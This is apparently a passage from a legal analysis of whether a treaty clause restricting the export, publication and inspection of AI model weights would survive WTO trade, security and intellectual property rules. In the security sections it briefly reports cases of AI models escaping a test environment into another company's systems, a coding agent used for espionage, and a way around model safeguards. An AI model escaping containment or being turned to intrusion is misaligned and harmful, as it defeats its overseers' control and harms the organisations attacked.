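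The European Communities proposed burying, storing, burning or recycling the old tyres instead. The Appellate Body agreed with the panel that the first three had health risks of their own and that recycling was too expensive to deal with enough tyres. Better enforcement of Brazil's existing scheme to collect and dispose of old tyres was not an alternative either, because the scheme and the ban worked together as parts of one policy. This reasoning would help A, whose export ban would be one part of a treaty that also provides for inspections and forbids publication.

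Governments may find it easier to prove that a trade restriction is necessary than the language of weighing costs and benefits suggests. *The meaning of 'necessary' in GATT Article XX and GATS Article XIV* (2007) argues that the Appellate Body has never really balanced costs against benefits, because it always lets members choose their own level of protection. If so, a government that will tolerate almost no risk can defend a very costly ban, as long as the ban works and no less restrictive measure would work as well.

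### Obedience to another treaty

Brazil still lost the tyre case at the second step. It had exempted its partners in MERCOSUR, a South American trade bloc, from the import ban after a MERCOSUR tribunal ruled against the ban in a case brought by Uruguay. The WTO panel accepted the exemption because Brazil was complying with a binding ruling and few tyres came in under it. The Appellate Body reversed that finding, holding that discrimination is unjustifiable if the reason for it has no rational connection to the measure's aim or works against that aim. Discarded tyres from Uruguay attract as many mosquitoes as those from Europe, so the exemption did not serve the ban's health aim. For the same reason, the Appellate Body objected to Brazilian court injunctions that let domestic firms import used tyres for retreading.

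So A could not justify its treatment of C merely by pointing to the AI treaty. It would need a safety reason, and it has a better one than Brazil had. B has accepted inspections and promised not to publish weights or pass them to non-parties, so the weights are arguably safer in B than in C.

The Appellate Body also observed that Brazil could have raised a health defence before the MERCOSUR tribunal but had not, so the two sets of rules did not necessarily conflict. Under the example clause, A could not raise such a defence, because the ban on transfers to non-parties has no exceptions.

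### Negotiation and flexibility in the shrimp case

The United States lost the first shrimp case but won the second without lifting its ban on shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the Appellate Body found that the United States had negotiated seriously with Caribbean and western Atlantic countries, with which it concluded a turtle convention, but not with Malaysia and the other complainants. The scheme also required exporting countries to adopt essentially the same policies as the United States, according to Quimbee's *United States—Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products*, a study aid for law students. It could block shrimp caught by the same methods that American boats used if the exporting country was not certified.

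The United States then changed how it applied the ban. In October 1998 it sent possible elements of a turtle convention to governments around the Indian Ocean and in South-East Asia. It took part in two conferences in 1999, and in July 2000 it helped negotiate a memorandum in Kuantan, Malaysia. It also revised its guidelines to accept foreign programmes comparable in effectiveness to its own.

Malaysia complained again, arguing that the United States had to conclude an agreement, not just try to negotiate one. The Appellate Body rejected this argument in 2001 because it would have let any country in the negotiations veto the ban. It required the United States to make comparable efforts with each group of countries, but the talks and results did not have to be identical.

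Negotiation therefore matters at the second step even though, after *US – Gambling*, it does not count as an alternative at the first. A should give C the same chance as B to shape the treaty, and inviting C to sign a finished text might not be enough. If C took part and then refused to join, its refusal alone would not make the ban unjustifiable. A would still have to accept safeguards that work as well as its own, which was the other half of the American solution.

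### Rare earths and free use at home

China defended its export taxes on rare earths as a health measure and its export quotas as conservation. Most of the panel held that Article XX could not excuse a breach of China's promise to give up most export taxes, an obstacle specific to China. The panel considered the health defence anyway and rejected it because China had not shown that taxing exports reduced pollution from mining, which occurs whether the buyer is Chinese or foreign. China could have taxed or limited the pollution directly.

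Article XX(g), a separate paragraph on conservation, applies only to measures that a state makes effective together with "restrictions on domestic production or consumption". China limited rare earth mining, but the panel found that its export quotas could encourage Chinese manufacturers to use more rare earths by keeping supplies at home. The Appellate Body upheld the result. It held that the domestic restrictions had to be real, though foreign and domestic users did not have to bear equal burdens.

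Article XX(g) does not help A, because weights are not an exhaustible natural resource. The problem of free use at home would also arise under the health defence, in judging whether the ban works and whether it discriminates. A could answer, as China could not, that the danger depends very much on who holds the product, whereas pollution from a mine is the same whoever buys the metal. A can inspect and prosecute a firm on its own territory, but not a buyer in C.

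That answer works only if A controls the weights at home, and the example clause requires little such control. The firm may sell a copy without a licence to anyone in A, and the buyer has no duty to keep the file secure. C could fairly ask why an unguarded server in A is safer than a guarded one in C. The United States had a similar weakness in the betting case. According to ASIL's *WTO Softens Earlier Condemnation of U.S. Ban on Internet Gambling*, the Appellate Body considered the ban justified except for the Interstate Horseracing Act, which was potentially discriminatory because it seemed to let American firms take remote bets that foreign firms could not.

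### What A would have to prove about the weights

A could act before a disaster by relying on tests of covered models with their safeguards removed, if these showed that someone with the weights could do serious harm that existing tools do not already make possible. It would also need evidence that a recipient can remove the safeguards in practice. Experts would not have to agree, because the Appellate Body held in 2001, in a case about a French ban on asbestos, that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources.

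The clause's threshold would be easier to attack than the claim that some models are dangerous. A weather-forecasting model trained with 10^26 operations would be covered, but A would struggle to show that its weights threaten anyone's life. Some dangerous models might also fall below the threshold, which no Chinese model had reached by 20 October 2026, according to estimates cited by ChinaTalk. If a buyer in C can get nearly the same capabilities from an open Chinese model, A's ban contributes little. A would have to show a real difference between covered models and open ones, and keep showing it as open models improve.

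### Supervised remote access as an alternative

The example clause lets A's firm sell remote access to customers in C. This helps A, because the ban affects trade less if those customers can still use the model without having the weights. C also cannot easily propose remote access as an alternative, because A already allows it, much as Brazil already had its scheme for old tyres. C would have to suggest something else, such as installing the weights in a guarded data centre in C that A's inspectors could visit. A could reply that a single theft there would be irreversible, but A's own data centres run the same risk, so A would need evidence that those in C were more exposed.

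A total ban that also covered remote access would be harder to defend. C could propose supervised access, with identity checks, records of use, limits on dangerous requests and the power to close accounts. A would cite *US – Gambling* on the speed and anonymity of remote services, and point to the reported way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models. But Fable's return with extra safeguards suggests that supervision was reasonably available, at least for that model, and a panel would probably ask why it was not enough.

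### When C accepts equal safeguards

Suppose C stays out of the treaty but passes an equally strict law. It lets the treaty's inspectors in, bans publication of covered weights and forbids their transfer to countries without the same rules. The first paragraph of the clause still bars the sale, although the relevant conditions in B and C are much the same and the main difference is that C has not signed. This is close to turning away shrimp caught by the approved method.

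A could argue that a treaty is a firmer commitment than a law, which C's parliament might repeal. The point has some force, but B could presumably withdraw from the treaty too, and A could ask C to make its promise binding in a separate agreement. A could also argue that the ban gives countries a reason to join, as the trade bans in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did. That argument is much stronger against a country that rejects the safeguards than against one that has adopted them.

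C might also argue that the ban is a disguised restriction on trade, because customers who cannot buy the weights have to keep renting the model from servers in A, which benefits A's data centres. But A's own developer also loses a sale, so C would probably need further evidence, such as officials promoting the ban as industrial policy.

### How a panel might rule on the example clause

A's case would be strongest if tests showed that a covered model lets a small group kill many people and that no freely available model does. A would also have domestically restricted who may hold the weights and negotiated with C for years, and C would have refused any inspection. A panel could then find that the export restriction serves a vital aim, contributes materially to it and has no equally safe alternative. A would also have a safety reason for treating B better than C, so it might well win.

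C could win without disputing the danger, by arguing that the clause covers harmless models, allows unsecured sales within A and gives a non-party no way to qualify through equal safeguards. The last defect is probably the most serious, at least if C has such safeguards or is willing to adopt them. The United States kept its shrimp ban by revising its own guidelines, but A could not license a sale to C without breaking the AI treaty. C therefore has the better case on the sale of weights under the current clause, though no panel has applied either exception to AI models.

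The ban on publication is safer because it treats every country alike, so if a panel treated it as an export restriction, the argument would be mostly about necessity. A milder measure would also be hard to find, because once a file is public, the developer cannot supervise the people who download it or take it back from them. C could suggest publishing a weaker version of the model, or delaying publication until outside experts have tested it. If those tests found no danger, A would have to explain why it still needed the ban.

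## When national security excuses a trade restriction

If state A relied on GATT Article XXI, the security exceptions, it would avoid the two tests that were hardest to meet under the general exceptions. Article XXI has no opening paragraph against unjustifiable discrimination, so A would not have to explain why C cannot qualify by adopting equal safeguards. It also lets a government judge for itself whether its measure is necessary. But the article applies only in listed circumstances, and governments disagree about whether a WTO panel may decide if one of them exists.

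Paragraph (a) allows a member to withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Paragraph (b) allows any action "which it considers necessary" to protect those interests, as long as the action comes under one of three headings:

- (i) fissionable materials, such as uranium for reactors or bombs, and the materials they come from;
- (ii) traffic in arms, and traffic in other goods carried on "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment";
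- (iii) action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

Paragraph (c) covers action that a member takes to carry out its obligations under the United Nations Charter to maintain peace and security.

GATS Article XIV bis repeats most of GATT Article XXI's security exception for services. It adds fusionable materials, the fuel of hydrogen bombs, and omits arms traffic. Its military exception covers services supplied directly or indirectly to provision a military establishment. It also requires members to inform the WTO's services council of security measures as fully as possible.

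### The ruling on Russian transit

No panel interpreted Article XXI until *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). In 2016 Russia stopped lorries and trains bound for Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic from entering directly from Ukraine. They had to go through Belarus instead, with seals and registration cards, and Russia banned the transit of some goods altogether. When Ukraine complained, Russia invoked Article XXI's emergency heading and argued that the panel had no power to review its plea. Russia barely described the emergency because it wanted to keep wars and similar crises out of the WTO.

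The panel decided for itself whether there was an emergency. It defined one as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes do not qualify unless they give rise to defence, military or public order interests. By December 2016 the UN General Assembly had recognised that the situation between Russia and Ukraine involved armed conflict, and several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia. The panel found that an emergency had existed since 2014 and that Russia had acted during it.

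The rest of the test was much easier for Russia. A member generally defines its own essential security interests, which concern protecting its territory and people from outside threats and keeping order at home. It must do so in good faith and describe the interests well enough to show that they are genuine. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more detail it must give. The panel found Russia's vague account "minimally satisfactory" because the emergency was so close to armed conflict. The measures also could not be so remote from the emergency that it was implausible Russia had adopted them for its security. Russia could decide for itself whether they were necessary.

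Russia won, and WTO members adopted the report on 26 April 2019. It is still the only legally binding ruling on the security exceptions, because the losing governments appealed the later ones to an Appellate Body that no longer had enough members to hear them.

### The rulings on piracy, steel and labels

*Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights* (2020) shows how a security plea can fail even in a real emergency. Saudi Arabia cut all ties with Qatar in June 2017. Soon afterwards, a service called beoutQ began pirating the broadcasts of beIN, a Qatari sports network. Saudi measures kept beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers, and the authorities did not prosecute the pirates. The panel applied the Russian test to the security exception in TRIPS, which uses the same words, and found an emergency. It excused the measures that kept beIN from hiring lawyers because they fitted a policy of ending all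 contact with Qataris, but not the failure to prosecute, which had no plausible connection with that policy and also harmed copyright owners from other countries. Saudi Arabia appealed, and the two states later settled. Qatar had also challenged the United Arab Emirates, which pleaded security under all three agreements, according to *Security Exception in WTO Law*, but that case never reached a ruling.

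In March 2018 the United States imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, arguing that imports were weakening industries its defence might need. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye each challenged the tariffs at the WTO, and in December 2022 the panels ruled against the United States. They held that an emergency must be at least comparable to war in its effect on international relations, and that worldwide overcapacity in steel was not. Governments had already recognised the overcapacity as a common problem, and the G20 had set up a forum on it in 2016.

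Later that month the United States also lost *US – Origin Marking* (2022). After China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, the United States required goods made there to be labeled as originating in China. The panel took American concerns about Hong Kong's freedoms seriously, but it would have excused the requirement only if relations between states had broken down or nearly done so, and trade and other cooperation between the two sides had largely continued. The United States appealed both sets of rulings and announced that it would not remove the tariffs in response.

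*The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2019) suggested that even the United States might meet the "heightened tension or crisis" test for its metal tariffs, though this was perhaps a minority view. The 2022 panels read the test more strictly, which makes the emergency exception much less useful for an AI treaty.

### Who decides whether security is at stake

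The United States holds that each state judges its own security and that a panel may only record that a state has invoked the exception. In the Russian case, it first wrote that the panel had no authority to review Russia's use of the exception. It later accepted that the panel had jurisdiction but called the dispute "non-justiciable", because no legal standard exists for judging what a government considers necessary. The United States reads the words "which it considers" as applying to all of paragraph (b), including the three headings.

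The panel accepted that the grammar allowed this reading but found that the structure ruled it out. The headings limit a government's discretion, which they could not do if that government decided whether they applied. A member could then escape its trade obligations by announcing that it wished to. The panel also rejected the argument that the matter was too political, since the International Court of Justice (ICJ) answers legal questions even when their background is political.

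The drafting history mostly supports the panel. According to a study of American archives that the panel cited, the US delegation was divided over the exception in 1947. The War Department's representative wanted each country to interpret it for itself, free from dispute settlement. Others feared that countries would abuse such a rule, and they won the vote. An American delegate then told the conference that the exception must not be so broad that countries could adopt commercial measures "under the guise of security".

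The same delegate also made a statement that helps the United States. When Australia asked whether security measures would remain open to dispute settlement, he replied that nobody could call such a measure a violation, but that a country harmed by it could still seek redress. The panel took this exchange to mean that the exception was subject to dispute settlement. It could also mean that a complainant may ask for compensation but not for a ruling that the measure is unlawful.

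Practice under the GATT has been mixed since 1947. When Czechoslovakia complained in 1949 that American export licensing discriminated against it, GATT members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1, with three abstentions. Britain's delegate said that every country must be the final judge of its own security. But when Sweden defended quotas on imported footwear in 1975 by arguing that it needed its own shoe industry in wartime, many governments doubted the claim. After reviewing both episodes, *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024) concludes that practice does not support a wholly self-judging exception. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* adds that the GATT refers to "essential" rather than "national" security, which implies that a state cannot justify itself by a purely domestic decision.

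The panels have the better legal argument, but the United States is probably right that a ruling will not make a government give up a measure it regards as vital. On the panels' reading, A has to bring its ban under one of the headings, and declaring that AI threatens its security would not be enough.

### Proposals to end review

The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (23 March 2026) asks members to adopt the American reading as an official interpretation. Each member would decide for itself whether its action was necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances existed. A panel would note the plea without reviewing it. The interpretation would cover goods, services and intellectual property.

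A similar proposal from the Biden administration in December 2024 still let a country harmed by a security measure bring a "non-violation" complaint, which seeks compensation for a lost trade benefit without alleging a breach. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) asks whether the Trump administration still accepts that remedy, which its own paper leaves out. C would find the remedy hard to use in any case, because such complaints usually concern benefits that a country could expect from a tariff concession, and A never promised C access to its AI models.

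An official interpretation needs the votes of three-quarters of the members, or 125 of 166, though in practice they try to act by consensus. The plan has strong opponents. *WTO: US, EU, China clash over core rules* (Kanth, 2026) quotes an unnamed official who called it dangerous because Washington could use it to justify any action. In its February reform paper, China complains of the "abuse of security exceptions" without naming the United States. The South Centre's *Into the Void* (2026) warns of a "zone of immunity" for industrial policy that most developing countries could not use. Law360 reported that the General Council meeting that left the e-commerce moratorium unresolved also ended without a decision on reform.

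The main 2026 ruling against the United States did not develop the law on Article XXI, because the United States did not plead security. In January a panel found that US tax credits favouring American-made clean energy equipment broke several WTO rules. According to ASIL's *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives*, the United States defended them only as a protection of public morals.

If members adopted the American interpretation, A could defend every part of the example clause by invoking the exception, and C could do the same for any restriction it imposed in return. According to the Cato Institute, governments used the exception sparingly for seven decades, but security claims have recently spread. In *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* (2026), Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, accepts that governments may invoke Article XXI for controls on AI technology but expects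 others to respond in kind if such controls become broad and permanent. He considers a general WTO agreement on export controls unlikely soon and suggests examining the controls in the regular reviews of members' trade policies instead.

### Information and fissionable materials

Paragraph (a) would not excuse the ban on selling weights to C. It protects a government from having to furnish information itself. The GATT requires A only to let a firm sell weights, not to hand over anyone's weights, so the firm would be the one disclosing the information.

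In a dispute, A might still need paragraph (a), because to prove that a model is dangerous it would have to rely on tests that could show an attacker what to do. The United States invoked the paragraph in 1949, when it refused to tell Czechoslovakia which goods it considered most strategic. But a government that withholds its evidence may fail to prove its case. Russia also cited paragraph (a) to avoid explaining itself, and succeeded mainly because the conflict was public knowledge. The danger of a particular AI model, by contrast, may be known only to its developer and a few officials.

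A party could not use paragraph (a) to keep the treaty's inspectors away from the weights, because that paragraph limits only duties under the GATT. A right to refuse inspection would have to be in the AI treaty itself, and the example clause does not include one.

The heading on fissionable materials is narrow. If tests showed that a model could guide someone through enriching uranium, A could argue that stopping its sale "relates to" those materials. In the Russian case, the panel recalled that these words require a close and genuine relationship between the measure and its aim. A ban on that model might meet this standard, but the example clause would not, because it covers every model above 10^26 operations, including those that could not help anyone enrich uranium.

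### Whether weights supply a military establishment

The military heading suits AI models better because it covers ordinary goods that end up with armed forces. The drafters added "directly or indirectly" in August 1947. In the Geneva talks, a delegate asked about iron ore that was exported to ordinary smelters abroad but might end up in weapons. The reply was that the exception would apply if the exporting country was satisfied that the transaction's purpose was to supply a military establishment, immediately or ultimately.

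On that answer, A could certainly stop a sale of weights to C's army or one of its contractors. A could probably also stop a sale to a civilian company if it had good reason to believe the company was buying for the army. Weights are easier to divert than ore because the company can pass on a copy and keep its own, so A would see no shortfall in the civilian supply.

The military usefulness of AI models is easy to show. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes an espionage campaign, detected in September 2025, in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, though only a few intrusions succeeded. In July 2026, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, the open Chinese model, completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts,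 while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven.

C can respond to this evidence that the espionage group used remote access, which the example clause does not restrict, and that anyone may download Kimi K3. Neither answer is decisive, because Article XXI does not require a government to prove that its restriction is necessary.

The word "purpose" makes this heading hard for A to use. If a hospital group in C buys a model to read scans, the sale is not made for the purpose of supplying an army just because an army could use the same model. Otherwise the heading would also cover computers, lorries and steel, and would limit very little. A might argue that C's law obliges companies to share technology with the armed forces. That could justify banning sales to a country with such a law, but the example clause bans sales to every non-party, including neutral states with small armies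 and strict controls. No panel has yet interpreted this heading, but one would probably accept the clause for military buyers and for countries where diversion to military use is likely, and reject it for the rest.

General-purpose weights are also unlikely to count as "implements of war", although a model trained specifically to select targets might. The GATS would let A refuse C's defence ministry remote access. Publishing weights is harder to fit under this exception because, although armies could download them, the firm would not normally have posted them to supply a military.

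### Whether a standing risk is an emergency

Under the rulings so far, a lasting risk of catastrophe from AI is probably not an "emergency in international relations". The Russian panel used a dictionary definition of an emergency as a situation that "arises unexpectedly and requires urgent action", whereas the example clause would follow years of negotiation and has no end date. The 2022 panels also looked for a situation comparable to war or a near-breakdown of relations. But A and C might be friendly countries that trade normally in everything except weights, and A's firm could still sell C remote access.

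The danger must also affect relations between states. The discovery that led to the American letters of June 2026 was sudden, but it concerned the safeguards on one company's models. *Sovereign by necessity?* recounts that in July several OpenAI models with reduced safeguards got out of a test environment and into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. That was alarming, but it did not by itself set one government against another.

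A's best reply is that states should not have to wait for the disaster. In a 1961 debate on its boycott of Portuguese goods, Ghana argued that a potential danger, as well as an actual one, can threaten a country's security. The Russian panel's definition of an emergency includes latent armed conflict. If C's government were preparing AI-enabled attacks on A's power grid, A could plead an emergency before the first attack. That would excuse measures against C while the crisis lasted, but hardly a permanent ban on sales to all non-parties.

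An article on the website Bot Populi criticises a draft WTO agreement on electronic commerce for copying these exceptions. It argues that they are too narrow for AI, because military use is no longer confined to wartime and AI can compromise critical infrastructure. This is a good reason to write a broader exception into new agreements, but it also implies that the existing exceptions do not fully cover these risks.

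### What a joint finding would add

If the treaty's preamble declared that the spread of covered weights threatens every party's essential security, it would help A with the easier parts of the test. A finding by many governments, based on published evidence, is better proof of good faith than one government's claim about its own industry. The declaration would also describe the security interest in the detail that the Russian panel required for less typical emergencies, and make the ban on sales more plausible as a security measure, at least for models that the evidence covered.

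The finding would help less with the headings, because a panel decides for itself whether they apply. C did not sign the treaty, so A and B cannot change what "emergency" means for C by agreeing on it between themselves. The panel in the Russian case gave weight to the General Assembly's view, but the Assembly was describing an armed conflict already under way. Steel overcapacity did not count as an emergency even though the G20 had expressed concern about it.

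C could even use the treaty against A, because licences, a technical threshold and routine inspections look like the regulation of a hazardous product, which belongs under the general exceptions for health. A could plead both the general and the security exceptions, since a measure may protect health and security at once. But the more the treaty resembles ordinary safety regulation, the more a panel would expect A to satisfy the general exceptions, including the rule against unjustifiable discrimination. Findings about particular military threats, renewed at fixed intervals, would support a security plea better than a general statement that AI is dangerous.

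### The Security Council route

Paragraph (c) offers A the safest defence, but only if the UN Security Council acts. Under the Charter, if the Council determines that a situation threatens the peace, it can order measures short of force, including trade restrictions, and UN members must carry out its decisions. If the Council decided that all states must prevent the transfer of certain weights, A would be acting under a Charter obligation when it blocked the sale to C. A would not need to show an emergency or a military buyer. The defence would work even against a WTO member outside the UN, such as Taiwan.

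Paragraph (c) omits the words "which it considers", so a panel could decide for itself what the resolution required. A recommendation, a General Assembly resolution or the AI treaty itself would not be enough, because none of them creates the necessary obligation under the Charter. The ban would also have to stay within the Council's decision. If the Council required only export licensing, A could not rely on paragraph (c) for a flat ban.

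The UN Security Council has already imposed general rules against a continuing danger. Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires all states to pass laws prohibiting terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports of related materials. It isn't limited to one country or crisis, and it has no end date. A resolution on AI weights would go further in one respect, because it would restrict a product that most buyers want for peaceful work. It would also need to define clearly which models it covered.

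Outside the WTO, Charter Article 103 would also help A where a trade or intellectual property treaty has no security exception, because it makes obligations under the Charter prevail over those under any other international agreement. The ICJ applied the article in 1992, in a case about the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya relied on an aviation treaty to resist handing over two suspects, but the Security Council had ordered it to comply with the requests for them. The Court refused Libya interim protection because its preliminary view was that the Council's decision prevailed. It would probably treat a binding Council decision on AI weights the same way.

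The obstacle is political, because a Security Council decision needs nine of fifteen votes and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. An abstention does not count as a veto. A permanent member that stayed out of the AI treaty would be very unlikely to vote to cut itself off from other countries' models. The route is therefore realistic only if all five joined the treaty or at least tolerated it, and it would then work mainly against smaller non-parties. Those states might resent a rule imposed by the leading AI powers. They would also find it hard to remove if it had no end date, because lifting it would take another decision, which any permanent member could veto.

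## Whether intellectual property rules protect the transfer or secrecy of weights

TRIPS has no general rule against export restrictions, but it also has no list of general exceptions, so state A could not plead the protection of health as it could under the GATT. Whether A needs a defence depends on what rights TRIPS gives the owner of weights. The example clause's ban on sales would take away a right to sell abroad, but it would not affect owners who only have a right to stop other people from copying or using the weights.

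Under Article 1.3, members owe TRIPS protection only to the nationals of other members, so A may in principle treat its own companies worse than foreign ones. The agreement matters mainly when the weights belong to a foreign owner, such as a company from C that trains its models in A, or when A's measure affects rights that its own firm holds in other countries.

### Copyright, patents and trade secrets in weights

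Article 10 requires members to protect computer programs by copyright, as literary works. It is unsettled whether a file of weights is a program. In a patent case about a neural network that recommends music, the English Court of Appeal decided in 2024 that the network was a computer program, and the UK Supreme Court agreed in February 2026. The term might mean something different in copyright law, but weights determine how a computer processes its input, which is roughly what a program does.

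The harder problem is authorship. In March 2025 a US federal appeals court held, in a case about a computer-generated picture, that a work needs a human author to have copyright. A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets a model's weights. Engineers choose the architecture, the data and the training method, but Article 9.2 of the WTO's *TRIPS Agreement* excludes "procedures, methods of operation or mathematical concepts as such" from copyright. Article 10 protects compilations of data whose selection or arrangement is an intellectual creation, but weights fit this poorly too, since training determines both their values and their places in the file. Copyright in weights is doubtful, though the code that runs them is certainly protected.

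Recent rulings on weights have mostly concerned whether they infringe other people's copyright. In November 2025 the High Court in London rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images that the weights of an image model were an infringing copy of its photographs, because the weights did not store them. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, which they could reproduce almost word for word. The US Copyright Office had taken a middle position that May, saying that the answer depends on how much protected expression a particular model has memorised.

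Patents can cover methods of building or running a model, but not the weights as a set of numbers. In September 2025 a review panel of the US patent office accepted that a method of training a model on new tasks while preserving what it learned from earlier ones could be eligible for a patent. The applicant has to publish the method, and a patent is valid only in the country that grants it.

Trade secret law is the form of intellectual property that best fits the weights of a closed model. Article 39.2 of the TRIPS Agreement protects information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and is subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer can sell remote access to a model while keeping its weights secret, but publishing the weights ends their trade secret protection. No WTO panel appears to have interpreted Article 39, so predictions about how it applies to weights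 are less certain than predictions about trademarks or patents.

### A right to stop others

The argument that intellectual property gives no right to sell comes largely from a dispute about food names. The United States and Australia challenged a European regulation that protected names such as Dorset Blue Cheese, but protected foreign names only if the foreign government ran or vouched for an inspection system. In 2005 the WTO panel observed that TRIPS generally grants negative rights to prevent certain acts rather than positive rights to exploit something. It inferred that governments can pursue many public aims without an exception, because their measures fall outside the rights that TRIPS protects.

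In June 2020, the Appellate Body ruled on a challenge to Australia's plain packaging law, which required all cigarettes to come in uniform packs without logos. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Australia* (2020), the ruling confirmed that trademark owners may prevent others from using their marks but have no positive right to use them. Zhou (2020), in *What the WTO Appellate Body decision on plain packaging means*, notes that courts in Britain, France and Uganda had reached the same view. Plain packaging deprives a logo of most of its commercial purpose. The example clause restricts owners less, because they can still use the weights, sell them within A and rent them out to customers abroad.

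Trademarks are also the only case in which TRIPS directly limits how governments may regulate use. Article 20 forbids special requirements that unjustifiably encumber the use of a trademark. INTA, the trademark owners' association, reports that the tribunal had to consider the owner's legitimate interest in using the mark and how far the law prevented the mark from serving its purpose. The complainants still failed to show that Australia's law was unjustifiable. TRIPS has no counterpart to Article 20 for copyright, patents or trade secrets, which suggests that its drafters did not mean to protect the use of these in the same way.

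Two older treaties support this reading, and TRIPS incorporates most of their rules. Article 17 of the Berne Convention on copyright preserves each government's power to control or prohibit the circulation of a work. The Paris Convention says a country may not refuse a patent because its law restricts sales of the product, which presupposes that countries may restrict such sales. But a government that bans circulation must leave the intellectual property right in place. China denied copyright to works that its censors had prohibited, and a WTO panel found in 2009 that this breached TRIPS. A could therefore forbid a foreign owner to export weights, but if copyright protects the weights, A would still have to let the owner sue anyone who copied them.

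C's best textual reply is that Article 27.1 prohibits discrimination by field of technology in the enjoyment of patent rights, and the example clause singles out AI. However, those rights are mainly the rights to exclude others listed in Article 28, and the clause doesn't reduce them. In a 2000 case on Canadian drug patents, a panel also distinguished discrimination from different treatment and accepted that governments may respond to problems that exist only in certain product areas.

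### The right to license a patent

Article 28.2 is more troublesome for A, because it does give patent owners the right to transfer their patents and "conclude licensing contracts". Until recently, a country seemed able to comply simply by including this right in its patent law. In a 2025 arbitration between the European Union and China, the arbitrators interpreted the article as requiring more.

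The dispute was about patents on technology that products must use to comply with a technical standard, such as one for mobile phones. The owners promise to license these patents on fair terms, and often go to court over what is fair. Chinese courts had begun to order owners not to sue outside China, with fines of up to a million yuan a day. The panel largely accepted China's argument that TRIPS only required China to protect patents in its own territory. In July 2025 the arbitrators reversed that finding. Their award holds that a member must apply TRIPS in its own territory "without frustrating" the protection that other members give in theirs. It also holds that patent owners must be able to meaningfully exercise their right to conclude licences, which includes negotiating the terms. According to IPPT's *WTO Arbitration* (2026), the Chinese policy broke Article 28.2 because it removed the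 main incentive for manufacturers to negotiate.

C could try to use the award against the example clause. Suppose C has granted A's firm a patent on the method used to run the firm's model, which includes the right to license that method. If A forbids the firm to send the weights, a licence loses much of its value, because the licensee gets permission to use the method but doesn't get the model.

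This argument would probably fail. The firm can still license its patent to anyone in C, set its own price and sue infringers in C's courts, whereas the Chinese orders kept owners out of court. The arbitrators' test also depends on the circumstances of each case, and they stressed that China had not considered, in its policy or in its courts, whether owners could still exercise their rights abroad. A could answer that criticism by considering the question when it drafts its law.

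An export rule that covered patent licences would be riskier. China's registration duty, for example, treats a licence of intellectual property as an export of technology. A government that used such a rule to forbid a licence in C would prevent the contract that Article 28.2 mentions. The example clause avoids this because it restricts only the transfer of weights.

The award's influence is uncertain in any case. It binds only the European Union and China, which agreed to arbitration because the Appellate Body no longer functions. The arbitrators based their reasoning on Article 1.1, and South Centre's *WTO arbitration on China's standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance* (2026) argues that they departed significantly from its established reading. Another panel might prefer the older view that each country is responsible only for its own system.

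### Disclosure to inspectors

The fourth paragraph of the example clause needs a different analysis because a trade secret is a right to stop others, including inspectors, from obtaining information. A foreign company whose weights are stored in a data centre in A could therefore object to inspection without claiming any right to sell.

Article 39.2, however, only requires members to let owners prevent others from acquiring or using a secret "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". A footnote gives breach of contract and breach of confidence as examples, and an official who examines weights under a published law commits neither. The phrase's limits are unclear, partly because the negotiators rejected an American proposal to list theft, bribery and espionage, but lawful inspection is very different from any of these.

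Article 39.3 applies when a government requires companies to submit secret test data before it allows sales of medicines or farm chemicals that contain new chemical entities. The government must protect the data against unfair commercial use. It must also keep the data confidential, unless disclosure is necessary to protect the public or it has taken steps to prevent such use. The rule does not cover weights. The drafters evidently knew that regulators demand secrets, and they set conditions on the practice in these two industries but did not forbid it in any industry.

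But A's duty under Article 39.2 continues after the inspection. If an inspector from B copied the weights and gave them to a company in B, that would be a breach of confidence, and the owner would need some way to prevent or stop it. Officials of international bodies often have immunity from national courts. If the treaty gave its inspectors such immunity and offered the owner no other remedy, A would struggle to show that it protected the secret.

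Weights also need more protection than most information that regulators see. A leaked drug file helps a competitor to get a product approved, whereas leaked weights are the product itself. A would be safer if a small expert group examined the weights on the owner's premises, took no copy and could not share what it learned with other agencies. The example clause requires only "access", so A could arrange inspections this way, but the clause does not oblige it to. Confidentiality rules in the treaty itself would be a better solution.

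### Forced sharing and destruction

A stricter treaty might require developers to share weights with other parties, perhaps through a common laboratory, or to destroy the weights of models that inspectors judge too dangerous. The example clause requires neither. A duty to share weights would be the most likely to breach TRIPS.

For patents, Article 30 allows exceptions that are limited, do not unreasonably conflict with normal exploitation, and do not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. In the Canadian case, the panel let makers of generic drugs use a patented invention to obtain regulatory approval, but not to stockpile drugs for sale before the patent expired. Running a patented method to test a model for dangerous abilities would resemble the permitted use, but letting every party's laboratories use the method for their own products would not.

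Governments that want wider use of a patented method can issue a compulsory licence under Article 31. They must consider each case on its merits, pay the owner adequate remuneration and normally try to negotiate first, although they can skip negotiation in a national emergency. The use must mainly supply the domestic market, which makes these licences poorly suited to a treaty meant to share models between countries. A compulsory licence also only permits use of the method, so the licensee must still obtain the weights from an owner who may be unwilling to share them.

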